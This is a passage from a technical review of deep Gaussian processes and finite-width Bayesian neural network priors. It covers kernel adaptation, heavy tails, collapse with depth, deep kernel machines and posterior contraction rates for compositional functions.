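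As the inner layer widens, the deep GP approaches an ordinary GP, and its prediction goes from an average over kernels, weighted by the data, to a prediction from a single fixed kernel.

Pleiss and Cunningham illustrate the difference with noisy measurements of a step function that jumps at x = 0. A good kernel for these data has long correlations on the two flat parts and short ones around the jump. A deep GP with two squared-exponential layers and width 1 can have such a kernel, because its inner function can map all inputs left of the jump to nearly one value and all inputs right of it to another. The fitted model reproduced the jump, and its posterior covariance had the expected pattern. In the wide limit, the kernel is stationary and gives the same covariance to every pair of inputs the same distance apart, so a short length scale would make the flat parts wiggly and a long one would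 smooth out the jump.

An ordinary GP with an unknown length scale can also average over kernels, without any depth. But each of those kernels is stationary, so none suits the step. The inner function helps because it can stretch some regions of the input space and compress others. Pleiss and Cunningham also looked for adaptation on six regression datasets. They drew inner functions from the posterior and measured how probable each resulting kernel made the training data. The kernels from narrower deep GPs almost always fitted better, and as width increased, the fit approached that of the limiting GP. In Bayesian neural networks, the kernels fitted best with 8 to 16 hidden units, probably because narrower networks have too few features.

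### Exact priors for networks of finite width

Ordinary networks have no infinitely wide layers, so their kernels are always somewhat random. For ReLU networks without biases, two groups independently found the exact distribution of the output at one input: Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, and Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*. Their densities use the Meijer G-function, a very general special function, but we can describe the distribution itself more simply. With the weights scaled to give variance one, the output is

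f = z√(A₁A₂…A_L),

where z is a standard Gaussian and each hidden layer contributes one independent factor. To draw the factor A_ℓ for a layer of width N_ℓ, toss a fair coin for each unit to decide whether it is on. Then add up the squares of one standard Gaussian for each active unit, and multiply by 2/N_ℓ.

For a given number of active units in each layer, a ReLU network acts like a narrower linear network, so Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan describe the ReLU prior as a mixture of the priors of linear networks. If all the units in any layer are off, the output is exactly zero. At a given input, this happens in 58% of draws with three hidden layers of two units each, but in only 0.3% with ten units per layer.

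Each factor A_ℓ has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 5/N_ℓ, so the kurtosis of the output is

3(1 + 5/N₁)(1 + 5/N₂)…(1 + 5/N_L).

With a single hidden layer of width H, this is also the kurtosis of the bottleneck network above. One narrow layer can greatly increase the kurtosis even when the other layers are wide. Hidden layers of 100, 2 and 100 units give a kurtosis of 11.6, compared with 3.5 if the middle layer also has 100 units.

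| Width of each layer | 1 hidden layer | 10 hidden layers | 100 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.15 | 4.89 | 395 |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | 3.15 | 4.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.15 |

The kurtosis is almost the same along each diagonal, where the ratio of depth to width is constant. If depth L and width N grow with a fixed ratio γ = L/N, the kurtosis tends to 3e^(5γ). Noci and colleagues proved that depth has no effect on the limit if depth grows more slowly than width, and that the moments beyond the variance diverge if depth grows faster. The ratio L/N therefore measures distance from the Gaussian limit better than width alone. For layers of unequal width, the sum of 1/N_ℓ replaces this ratio.

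At a fixed ratio, the moments converge to those of a Gaussian multiplied by an independent log-normal variable (one whose logarithm is Gaussian). The log-normal factor arises because the logarithm of A₁A₂…A_L is a sum of L independent terms. For γ = 1, the product still averages 1, but its median is about 0.08, so most random networks of this shape give outputs close to zero and a few give very large ones. Noci and colleagues sampled 10,000 networks of width 100 at depths up to 50, and the log-normal description fitted them closely.

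Noci and colleagues recount that in 2020 Hanin and Nica studied the gradients of ReLU networks in the limit where depth and width grow to infinity together. In 2021, Li, Nica and Roy found a similar log-normal limit for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, showed that the tails also become heavier from layer to layer. With L hidden layers, the probability of an output beyond r falls roughly like exp(−r^(2/(L+1))), up to constants. That is exp(−r) for one hidden layer and exp(−√r) for three, compared with exp(−r²) for a Gaussian. The exponent is the same at every finite width, but widening the network moves the heavy part of the tail to larger, less probable values.

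A popular approximation starts from the Gaussian limit and adds corrections in powers of 1/width. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point out that cutting off this expansion at any order gives a Gaussian density times a polynomial. This has light tails, so it can describe the centre of the network's output distribution but not its heavy tails. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, recast these corrections as interactions in a quantum field theory, which is mainly a change of language.

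A shallow network of finite width also has a non-Gaussian prior, so depth isn't necessary for non-Gaussianity. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of eight units has about the same kurtosis as one with ten hidden layers of 100 units each. But when the input is a single variable, the shallow network's functions have at most eight kinks. A deep network's prior can be clearly non-Gaussian even when every layer has many units.

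### Heavy tails without learned features

Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, show that heavy tails don't always mean a network can learn features. Noci and colleagues suggest that heavy tails might still help explain why finite networks often predict better than their infinite limits.

With one output and no biases, a linear network of any depth computes a linear function of its input. If we fix all the weights above the first layer, the coefficients of this function are independent Gaussians with a common variance s², which depends only on the fixed weights. We can therefore draw a function from the prior by drawing s and then a random linear function with that scale. Extra layers make s more variable and the tails heavier, but the kernel is always s² times the same fixed function of the inputs. The data can change the scale of this kernel but not which inputs count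 as similar. If the measurements are noiseless, the scale cancels from the posterior mean, so networks of every depth and width give the same prediction and differ only in their error bars.

We can also estimate how much the data determine s. In a linear network with L hidden layers of width N, the logarithm of s² has a prior variance of about 2L/N. From n noiseless observations, with n smaller than the number of input dimensions, we can estimate it with a variance of about 2/n. The ratio of the prior variance to the estimation variance is therefore about Ln/N. With ten layers of 1,000 units and 1,000 observations, the ratio is 10, so the data determine the scale much more precisely than the prior does. With one layer of the same width and 100 observations, it is 0.1, and the prior is much more precise than the data. A network can be close to its Gaussian limit before training, with L/N small,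 and still have a posterior that depends on depth.

Hanin and Zlokapa analysed these networks in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022). Their formulas also use Meijer G-functions, which they interpret through products of independent gamma variables, one for each hidden layer and one that depends on the data.

### Finite-width theory with as many data as units

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze because the whole matrix of kernel values can vary between draws. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approximate theory for the case where the width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. This fits many real networks better than letting the width grow while the dataset stays fixed.

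The theory approximates each layer's random kernel matrix by a Wishart matrix, which is the product of a matrix with Gaussian columns and its own transpose. If the Gaussian matrix has N columns and the Wishart matrix R has mean M, then for any fixed vector t, the ratio tᵀRt/tᵀMt is a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. Because this distribution doesn't depend on t, a single number per layer can replace the kernel matrix, which has a million entries for 1,000 examples. Earlier work had already found that in a shallow fully connected network with one output, finite width only rescales the NNGP kernel, by an amount that depends on the data. The new theory describes the effect of finite width on a deeper network with at most one such number per hidden layer.

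Baglioni and colleagues compared their predictions with samples from the posteriors of finite networks, using up to about ten hidden layers and about a thousand training examples. In one set of tests, on handwritten digits with 200 units per layer and a smooth activation, the theory explained 99.9% of the variation in test error across depths and dataset sizes. The agreement worsened when depth and dataset size were both large. They also found that the posterior could have metastable states at more than about five hidden layers, in which a sampler can stay for a long time before moving on.

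If a few scale factors predict the test error this well, complicated changes to the kernel probably matter little in these fully connected networks. Finite width would then matter much less than the step-function example suggests. The two findings are compatible because the step example has a single narrow unit and a jump that a stationary kernel handles badly, while these networks have hundreds of units per layer. The evidence is weakest for deep networks trained on large datasets, where one might expect feature learning to matter most.

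In other architectures, finite width can change more than the overall size of the function. With several outputs, the scale factor becomes a small matrix that links them. In convolutional networks, the rescaling is local, so data can raise the weight of some image patches relative to others and thereby change which images are similar under the kernel.

### Infinite widths that keep learned features

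The fixed kernel results from how the standard infinite-width limit is taken, and other infinite-width limits avoid it. *A theory of representation learning gives a deep generalisation of kernel methods* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2021) constructs one for deep GPs. It describes the features of layer ℓ by a Gram matrix G_ℓ, in which each entry is the average product of the layer's activations for a pair of training inputs. In the prior, a wide layer's Gram matrix is close to K(G_{ℓ−1}), the result of applying the kernel to the Gram matrix of the layer below.

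Departures from this matrix become less probable as the layer widens. For a layer of width N, the log-prior is approximately −N times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two Gaussians with covariances G_ℓ and K(G_{ℓ−1}), which is zero when the matrices are equal and grows as they differ more. The log-likelihood of the labels doesn't grow with N, so in the infinite-width limit the prior dominates and every Gram matrix keeps its prior value.

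Yang and colleagues restore the balance by letting the number of outputs grow with the width. In practice, they copy the labels N times, which multiplies the log-likelihood by N. The Gram matrices then maximise

log P(Y | G_L) − ν₁KL₁ − … − ν_L KL_L,

where Y stands for the labels, KL_ℓ is the divergence for layer ℓ, and ν_ℓ is the relative width of that layer. A model that learns its Gram matrices this way is a deep kernel machine. Its Gram matrices are fixed numbers once the optimisation is complete, but unlike the NNGP kernel they depend on the labels.

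The smallest possible case has one training example with label 3, one hidden layer, a linear kernel and no noise. The Gram matrix is then a single number G, with prior value 1, and the objective up to a constant is

−½ log G − 9/(2G) − (ν/2)(G − 1 − log G).

Its maximum is at G = 3 for ν = 1, at 1.5 for ν = 10 and at 1.07 for ν = 100. A large label favours a larger G, and a larger ν keeps G closer to the prior. *Flexible Infinite-Width Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) varies ν to test how much representation learning different tasks need. As ν goes to infinity, the model becomes the standard NNGP.

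With more examples, the Gram matrices can change shape as well as scale. Yang and colleagues trained a deep GP with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 50 measurements from the yacht dataset. Its Gram matrices changed greatly during training and ended close to those of the corresponding deep kernel machine. Milsom and colleagues later extended the method to images in *Convolutional Deep Kernel Machines* (2023).

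Deep kernel machines learn features even at infinite width, by copying the labels. This is consistent with the collapse to a fixed kernel, because copying the labels changes the likelihood but not the prior. If each label is counted once, an infinitely wide network still has the NNGP posterior.

The other well-known alternative, the mean-field limit, changes the prior instead. It divides the output by an extra factor of √N, so the random function shrinks to zero as the network widens. Baglioni and colleagues explain that the features must then change substantially for the network to fit labels of ordinary size. At a width of 10,000, for example, a typical output before training is about 0.01, so a label of 1 is a hundred standard deviations away. Fitting that label with unchanged features and changing the features both reduce the log-probability by an amount proportional to N, so neither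 reduction becomes negligible as N grows. Huang and Deng describe mean-field theories as the main way to model changing representations, but consider finite width and finite data the key frontier beyond such limits. In the approximate theory of Baglioni and colleagues, mean-field scaling improves predictions mostly by reducing their variance, and much less by changing their average.

The kernel can also stay random at infinite width under the usual counting of labels, if a few hidden units keep a large influence. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) gives each hidden unit j its own random variance Vⱼ, shared by all its outgoing weights. The usual Gaussian prior is the special case where every Vⱼ is 1/N, with N the number of hidden units. Given the hidden units and their variances, the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is the sum of Vⱼφ(gⱼ(x))φ(gⱼ(x′))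 over all units, where gⱼ(x) is the weighted sum entering unit j. If the distribution of Vⱼ is so heavy-tailed that a few terms always dominate, this sum remains random however many units there are. The prior is then not Gaussian, by the criterion of Pleiss and Cunningham.

This is a modern form of Neal's proposal to use heavy-tailed weights, and it works with one hidden layer. An infinitely wide shallow network can therefore have heavy tails, linked outputs and a posterior that averages over kernels. But its kernels are more restricted than a deep network's, because each kernel is a sum of products of features, and each feature varies along only one direction of the input space. A second hidden layer with the same kind of prior can give a large weight to a feature that depends on several directions.

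## What happens when many Gaussian process layers are composed

With a few narrow layers, a deep GP can adapt its kernel to the data. But Duvenaud and colleagues found that adding more layers makes the prior less flexible. Draws from it become almost flat nearly everywhere, with rare and very steep jumps.

### Why the slopes shrink

Suppose a deep GP has one input and one GP per layer, and every layer has the kernel σ² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2w²)), with variance σ² and length scale w. The slope of one layer at any point is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ²/w². By the chain rule, the slope of the composition is the product of the layers' slopes, each evaluated at the output of the layers below. Because the kernel is stationary, the distribution of each slope doesn't depend on where it is evaluated, so the factors are independent.

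Each factor has size (σ/w)|Z|, where Z is a standard Gaussian. |Z| is half-normal, with mean √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Setting σ²/w² = π/2 therefore gives every layer a mean absolute slope of 1, and the composition also has a mean absolute slope of 1 at any depth.

The typical slope still shrinks. The log of the slope's magnitude is a sum over layers, and each layer contributes log|Z| + log(σ/w). Z² is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, so log Z² has mean −γ − log 2, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant, and variance π²/2. Since log|Z| is half of log Z², its mean is about −0.635 and its variance is π²/8 ≈ 1.23. The log(σ/w) term adds ½ log(π/2) ≈ 0.226, so the log slope falls by about 0.41 per layer on average, and the typical slope after ten layers is e^(−4.09) ≈ 0.017.

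With many layers, the sum of logarithms is approximately Gaussian, so the slope is approximately log-normal. (Equations 17 and 18 in the paper give twice the correct mean, which belongs to the squared slope, and a variance that grows with the square of the depth instead of the depth. The conclusion is the same.)

After ten layers, the log slope has a standard deviation of 3.5, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the slope by 33. The slope exceeds 1 at only about 11% of points, but those points account for about nine tenths of the function's total rise and fall. Changing σ/w doesn't reduce the spread, because it shifts every log slope by the same amount. Keeping the typical slope at 1 requires σ²/w² ≈ 3.56, and the mean absolute slope then grows by half with every layer, to about 60 after ten.

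Flat regions also persist, because once a layer maps two inputs to the same value, no later layer can separate them. Duvenaud and colleagues plotted ten-layer draws in which the function keeps returning to the same few values.

### One direction dominates

With several inputs, the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) replaces the slope. Its singular values are the factors by which the function stretches or shrinks a tiny ball of inputs along different axes. Duvenaud and colleagues proved that the Jacobian of a deep GP is a product of independent matrices with independent Gaussian entries if each kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, as the squared-exponential kernel is.

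In two dimensions with σ = w, a random Gaussian matrix changes the log length of a vector in any given direction by 0.058 on average, and the log area of any region by −0.577. Over many layers, a small circle becomes an ellipse whose long axis grows in log length by 0.058 per layer, so the log length of its short axis must change by −0.577 − 0.058 = −0.635 per layer. These two rates differ by log 2, so the ratio of the ellipse's length to its width typically doubles with each layer and reaches about a thousand after ten layers.

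In simulations with five dimensions, the largest singular value was much larger than the others after six layers. A two-dimensional cloud of points collapsed onto thin filaments at the same depth. Random neural networks of finite width also collapsed the cloud onto filaments, and they could shrink it to isolated points when all their hidden units saturated. A function that produces filaments responds locally to only one direction of its input, so a prior over such functions is poor for any task that depends on two properties at once.

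Wide layers greatly weaken the effect. Duvenaud and colleagues found that the singular values stayed similar for hundreds of layers when the width was above 100, and concluded that the networks in common use should be little affected. The mathematics of Gaussian matrix products supports this if the network has few inputs. At width 100, each of the largest singular values shrinks relative to the next larger one by only about 0.5% per layer. The smallest ones still shrink by half per layer relative to the next larger one, so a network with 100 inputs would quickly lose sensitivity to some input directions.

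### When whole functions become constant

Slopes describe only nearby inputs. *How Deep Are Deep Gaussian Processes?* (Dunlop, Girolami and colleagues, 2018) proves a result for all pairs of inputs, however far apart. If each layer consists of H independent GPs with the kernel above, and σ²/w² < 1/H, then with probability one the difference between the outputs at every pair of inputs shrinks to zero as the depth grows.

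The proof bounds the mean squared distance between two inputs after each layer. If two inputs to a layer are a distance r apart, the difference between their outputs from a single GP has variance 2σ²(1 − exp(−r²/(2w²))), which is at most σ²r²/w². A layer has H GPs, so it multiplies the mean squared distance by at most Hσ²/w². If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks exponentially with depth.

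This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it doesn't cover the example above, where H = 1 and σ²/w² = π/2. Taking logarithms again gives a sharper condition. For a given r, the new squared distance is the variance above times a chi-squared variable with H degrees of freedom. The logarithm of the squared distance therefore increases by at most log(σ²/w²) plus the logarithm of the chi-squared variable. If this bound is negative on average, the distance goes to zero by the law of large numbers. If it is positive on average, small distances tend to grow, and the outputs don't merge.

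| GPs per layer, H | Collapse proved by Dunlop and colleagues if σ²/w² is below | Actual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |

Widening the layers at a fixed length scale therefore prevents the collapse, but it also makes the outputs at different inputs nearly independent. Letting the length scale grow like √H, as in the earlier example with two squared-exponential layers, avoids this near-independence and makes σ²/w² equal to 1/H for σ = 1. That ratio is always slightly below the threshold in the last column, so such a deep GP collapses at every finite width, though more slowly when it is wide. Pleiss and Cunningham showed that it also approaches an ordinary GP as H grows, so widening it removes the adaptable kernel.

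Tong and Choi (2020), in *Characterizing Deep Gaussian Processes via Nonlinear Recurrence Systems*, derived a tighter bound on the mean squared distance. With H GPs per layer, if this mean is u at one layer, then at the next it is at most

2Hσ²(1 − (1 + u/(Hw²))^(−H/2)).

In their ten-layer test, this bound stayed close to the simulated mean, while the bound of Dunlop and colleagues grew exponentially. They concluded that a deep GP of width one does not collapse when σ²/w² exceeds 1, and simulations of 100 layers seemed to support this. But the distance can still shrink to zero when an upper bound on it stays positive. At a ratio of 3, for example, the log distance falls by only 0.09 per layer on average and varies by about 1.1, so after 100 layers, many runs will not yet appear to have collapsed.

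The spectral mixture kernel, a squared-exponential multiplied by a cosine, must collapse at some settings, although Tong and Choi report that it never does. The variance bound holds for every stationary kernel if we replace σ²/w² with the kernel's mean squared slope, so a deep GP of width one collapses whenever that value is below 3.56.

### Effective depth

Each layer of a deep GP depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just below, so Dunlop and colleagues treat the layers as a Markov chain whose states are functions. In many such chains, the influence of the starting state gradually fades, and the mixing time is roughly the number of steps this takes. Dunlop and colleagues call the mixing time the effective depth of the prior, because layers beyond it hardly change the distribution of the output.

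The effect of forgetting on the prior depends on the construction. A composition starts from the input, so once the chain has forgotten its start, its outputs no longer depend on the input. Dunlop and colleagues also study deep GPs in which every layer is a function of the input x, and the layer below only sets the length scale at each x. These chains also forget their first function, but their draws still vary with x, quickly in some regions and slowly in others. In simulations of seven layers, the deeper layers looked much alike. Extra layers in this construction are merely wasted, which may be why most applications use only a few.

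We can't determine from the theorems how many layers are useful. For one construction, the distance from the limiting distribution after n layers shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ε)ⁿ, but the ε in the proof is smaller than e^(−F/2), where F limits how much one layer can influence the next. In one-dimensional simulations of a rescaled version, F was 22,500, which would put ε below e^(−11,000). A simulated chain of 1,000 layers settled quickly, so the effective depth is probably small.

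Dunlop and colleagues also analysed layers that convolve the previous function with a new random one. Each layer multiplies every Fourier coefficient by an independent Gaussian, so the coefficients are products of random factors, as the slopes are. If the Gaussian's variance is between 1 and 3.56, the coefficient goes to zero in almost every draw as layers are added, while its mean square grows without limit.

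### Feeding the input to every layer

Duvenaud and colleagues, following a suggestion by Neal, gave every layer the original input alongside the previous layer's output. With one input, the next layer changes the composition's slope from s to a·s + b, where a and b are independent Gaussians with variance σ²/w². For a given s, the new slope is Gaussian with variance (σ²/w²)(s² + 1), which is never below σ²/w².

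This prevents the flattening at any depth. With σ²/w² = π/2, the slope is smaller than 0.017 in at most about 1% of draws, compared with almost half in the plain ten-layer deep GP. Steep places remain, however, because each layer turns a mean squared slope of v into (π/2)(v + 1), so the mean squared slope grows without limit as layers are added. Consistent with this, the published draws stay fairly smooth in some regions and vary rapidly in others. In five dimensions, the singular values remained similar even with 50 layers.

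Input connections also help when all the layers are infinitely wide. Repeatedly composing squared-exponential kernels normally leads to a constant kernel. If the input is attached at every step, the limiting kernel k instead satisfies k − log k = 1 + |x − x′|²/2. When the distance d = |x − x′| is small, k ≈ 1 − d, as for the exponential kernel, so the random functions are continuous but nowhere smooth.

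### Identity means and continuous depth

Another remedy gives each layer the identity as its mean function, so that the GP only adds a correction to the layer's input. The slope of each layer is then 1 plus a Gaussian. If the Gaussian has standard deviation 0.1, the log slope falls by about 0.005 per layer on average, and the typical slope is still 0.95 after ten layers but about 0.007 after 1,000. If the standard deviation is 1, the log slope falls by 0.21 per layer, compared with 0.635 without the identity mean. The identity mean slows the flattening but doesn't prevent it unless the corrections shrink as the network deepens.

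Tong and Choi argue that nonzero means prevent the problem altogether. Their argument works if the means at two inputs stay a fixed distance apart. But with an identity mean, that distance is the gap between the previous layer's outputs, which can shrink.

Tong and Choi also tested a simpler precaution, keeping the kernel's parameters away from the collapsed region during training. On handwritten digits, with two to four layers of 30 GPs each, a plain deep GP classified only about 10% of the images correctly, no better than guessing. With a limit on the length scale, the best model reached 91.2%. An earlier deep GP with nonzero means had reached 98.1%. Two to four layers of that width therefore need not give flat draws, and Tong and Choi attribute the failure to training, which moved the parameters into the collapsed region and could not get them out.

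*Deep learning with differential Gaussian process flows* (Hegde, Heinonen and colleagues, 2018) replaces the stack of layers with a continuous motion. A stochastic differential equation moves each input through space for a time T, with a GP governing both the direction and the random part of the motion. An ordinary GP then predicts the output from the final position. T corresponds to depth, and at T = 0 the model is an ordinary GP. In two dimensions, draws from the flow kept varying in both directions, while draws from a deep GP collapsed onto a curve. A smooth flow without noise can't merge two inputs, since their paths never meet. But it can bring them exponentially close, so a long flow may still produce nearly flat functions.

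*Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) developed this approach further. In its models, the motion itself carries the input to the output, and a GP supplies the drift, which is the motion's average direction and speed. One version, CDGP, uses a single kernel over position and depth, so the drift can vary with both. The other, FlowDGP, draws one drift from a GP and uses a small neural network to change it with depth.

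On a toy problem with 300 training points, a plain deep GP's errors rose sharply as depth increased from one to ten layers. A residual deep GP, which uses the identity path, also got worse, but less so. The continuous models stayed stable as T increased from 1 to 10.

Their benchmark results are weaker evidence about depth. On a small version of SARCOS, a robot-arm dataset, the root mean squared errors were as follows:

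| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse GP | 1.051 |
| Plain deep GP | 1.050 |
| Residual deep GP | 0.347 |
| GP with input-dependent noise | 0.345 |
| CDGP | 0.332 |
| FlowDGP | 0.323 |
| Neural stochastic differential equation | 0.302 |

The identity path accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the plain deep GP, and continuous depth adds little. A model without any extra layers does as well as the residual deep GP, so the plain deep GP's poor scores probably reflect failed training more than a lack of depth. On a dataset of household energy use, the plain, residual and continuous-depth (CDGP) models all had an error of 0.802, the same as the ordinary GP.

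Li and colleagues' theory also concerns training. It bounds how much the training objective can change when the parameters change slightly. For a plain deep GP, this bound can grow exponentially with depth, and for the continuous models, the general bound still grows exponentially with T. Neither bound shows whether functions drawn from the prior stay varied.

### One bottleneck followed by many wide layers

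In all the deep GPs above, the bottlenecks recur throughout the network. In the ReLU networks of Agrawal and colleagues, a single bottleneck can keep the output dependent on the input, however many wide layers follow it.

With biases, this depends on the weight variance v_w, which we scale so that v_w = 1 keeps the output variance constant in a network without biases. Let V(x) be the average squared activation in the bottleneck at input x, and let v_b be the variance of the biases. Each wide layer multiplies the variance by v_w and adds v_b. After D such steps, the output variance at x is

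v_w^D · (V(x) + r_D), where r_D = v_b(1/v_w + 1/v_w² + … + 1/v_w^D).

Only V(x) depends on the input. If v_w > 1, r_D converges to v_b/(v_w − 1), so V(x) keeps a fixed share of the variance. If v_w ≤ 1 and there are biases, r_D grows without limit and V(x)'s share of the variance shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose v_b = 0.09 and V(x) averages 1. With v_w = 1.1, the bottleneck's share of the variance never falls below 53%. With v_w = 1, it is 10% after 100 layers and continues to fall, and with v_w = 0.9, it is below 1% after 50. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as a phase transition at v_w = 1. They expect the best values to lie slightly above 1, because the share approaches its limit more slowly there.

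Biases change the limiting draw from the earlier ε√V(x) to a multiple of ε√(V(x) + v_b/(v_w − 1)), which still depends on the input only through V(x). Because ε is the same for every input, the output's sign is too, and a classifier that uses the sign would give every input the same label. The overall scale also grows rapidly with depth. With v_w = 1.1, the variance grows by a factor of about 14,000 over 100 layers.

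The order of the layers also matters. If infinitely many wide layers come before the bottleneck, inputs of equal length are indistinguishable by the time they reach it, and no later layer can recover the difference. The activation matters because with tanh or sine, the variance settles at the same value whatever V(x) was, so the bottleneck has no effect on the limit.

Agrawal and colleagues tried three small datasets and found that the likelihood was highest with one, five or seven wide layers after the bottleneck, depending on the dataset. The best models thus had some depth beyond the bottleneck, but were nowhere near the infinite-depth limit.

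## Statistical lower bounds: functions that no Gaussian process learns at the best rate

Priors can also differ in how fast their posteriors converge to the true function. Statisticians have proved that, for some functions built by composition, the posteriors of certain deep GPs converge faster than those of any Gaussian process.

### Posterior contraction and the minimax rate

Suppose we measure an unknown function f₀ at n random inputs, with independent noise. The posterior contracts at rate ε_n if, as n grows, it puts almost all its probability on functions within root-mean-square distance ε_n of f₀. The rate has to hold for every f₀ in some class at once, because for any single f₀ a prior tightly centred on it would do best.

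The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error over the class that any estimation method can achieve, as a function of n. A posterior that contracts at rate ε_n yields a point estimate with an error of that order, so no posterior can contract faster than the minimax rate over the whole class.

For functions of d variables with β derivatives, the minimax rate is n^(−β/(2β+d)). With one derivative and ten variables this is n^(−1/12), and halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. A GP with a suitable kernel reaches this rate, so smoothness alone is no argument for depth. But many functions of ten variables have more structure than that. A generalized additive function has the form

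f(x) = h(g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)),

where h and all the gᵢ are unknown functions of one variable. If their values lie between −1 and 1 and their slopes never exceed 1, the minimax rate is n^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors, however many inputs there are. A single function of one variable has the same rate.

Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022) proved in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions* that no mean-zero GP contracts faster than n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d)) over this class. The theorem covers every kernel, including those that change with n. The bound equals the minimax rate with two inputs and is slower with three or more. They proved a stronger bound for GPs with independent Gaussian coefficients in a wavelet basis, which consists of localised waves at many scales. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

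| | Rate | Error for d = 10, n = 10⁶ | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | n^(−1/3) | 0.010 | 8 times |
| Any GP, at best | n^(−(2+d)/(4+4d)) | 0.023 | 13 times |
| Wavelet GP, at best | n^(−1/(2+d)) | 0.32 | 4,096 times |

The wavelet GP's rate is the minimax rate for arbitrary functions of ten variables with one derivative, so the wavelet GP gets no benefit from the additive structure. Giordano and colleagues conjecture that no GP attains the general bound. They leave open whether every GP's rate gets slower as the number of inputs grows.

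The table shows how errors scale, but it leaves out constants and so can't be used to predict the error on a dataset of a million points. For ten inputs, the explicit bound on the posterior mean holds only with at least 2 × 12! ≈ 958 million observations, and it multiplies the rate by a few millionths.

Because of the slow rate, a GP's error bars contain the true function only if they are too wide by a factor that grows with n.

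### Why a fixed kernel fails

We can write any GP draw as a sum of fixed orthogonal functions φ₁, φ₂, … of norm one, with independent Gaussian coefficients of variance λ_k. The proof replaces the n measurements by one noisy measurement of each coefficient, with noise variance 1/n, which is equivalent to regression for large n. The posterior mean then multiplies the k-th measurement by

a_k = nλ_k/(1 + nλ_k).

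These factors depend on the kernel and on n but not on the observed values, so the posterior mean is linear in the data. For a target with coefficients θ_k, the expected squared error is the sum over k of

(1 − a_k)²θ_k² + a_k²/n.

The first term is the signal lost by shrinking, and the second is the noise that remains. Ideally, a_k would be close to 1 wherever θ_k² is well above 1/n, and close to 0 elsewhere. But the kernel fixes every a_k before anyone knows the target.

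Now take m orthogonal targets, each with squared norm at most m/n. In any basis, the average of θ_k² over these targets is at most 1/n, because the squared projections of φ_k onto orthogonal directions add up to at most one. On average, then, no coefficient stands out from the noise, whichever basis the kernel provides. Minimising over a_k shows that the average squared error is at least half the average squared norm of the targets. The GP therefore does little better than a prediction of zero everywhere. (The published inequality omits the factor of one half, which changes only the constants.)

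It remains to find many orthogonal targets in the class. Giordano and colleagues divide the unit cube into m = r^d small cubes and put one spike at the centre a of each:

f_a(x) = max(0, 1/(2r) − |x₁ − a₁| − … − |x_d − a_d|)

The spikes don't overlap, so they are orthogonal. Each is a generalized additive function, with gᵢ(xᵢ) = |xᵢ − aᵢ| and h(u) = max(0, 1/(2r) − u). Each spike's squared norm is proportional to r^(−(d+2)). Setting this equal to m/n = r^d/n makes r^(2d+2) proportional to n, so the squared error is of order n^(−(2+d)/(2+2d)). The theorem's bound is the square root of this.

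A nonlinear method can do far better on such targets. Suppose there are 1,024 possible spikes, each with squared norm 1,024/n, and the GP's basis consists of the spikes themselves. By symmetry, all the factors a_k should be equal, and the best value is ½, which gives a squared error of 512/n. A nonlinear method could instead keep only the largest measured coefficient and set the rest to zero. The true coefficient is 32 noise standard deviations high, while the largest of 1,024 noise values rarely exceeds five standard deviations, so this method nearly always finds the right spike and has a squared error of about 1/n.

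The second method does better because the data determine which coefficients it keeps. A deep GP's posterior can adapt in a similar way, since it averages over kernels with weights that depend on the data. An ordinary GP with a length scale fitted to the data is also nonlinear, and the theorem doesn't cover it. But one fitted length scale probably wouldn't help with the spikes, because they are copies of one another at different positions and the same length scale suits them all.

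### What this means for wide networks

A network whose hidden layers are all infinitely wide has a GP prior at any depth, so the lower bound applies to it. With three or more inputs, such a network can't reach the rate n^(−1/3) over this class, whether it has one hidden layer or a hundred. The proof assumes nothing about the factors a_k except that they don't depend on the observed values, so it also covers regression with the neural tangent kernel. If depth helps a network learn compositional functions at the best rate, it must do so through something that these infinite-width limits remove.

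However, the theorem does not separate one hidden layer from several, because the bound doesn't apply to shallow networks that aren't GPs, such as those with finite width or heavy-tailed weights. A second hidden layer does make the spikes easy to represent. With ten inputs, 20 ReLU units in the first layer compute the distances |xᵢ − aᵢ|, and one unit in the second adds them up and cuts off the result. No finite shallow ReLU network can represent such a spike exactly, because each unit's kink runs along a hyperplane across the cube. A wide shallow network can still approximate the spike, and the theorem gives no rate for priors over such networks.

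### Deep Gaussian processes that reach the best rate

Finocchio and Schmidt-Hieber (2022) gave the matching upper bound in *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors*. Sampling from their prior starts with drawing a composition structure, which specifies how many functions to compose, how many components each function has, which variables each component uses and how smooth each component is. Each component is then drawn from an independent GP over only the variables it uses.

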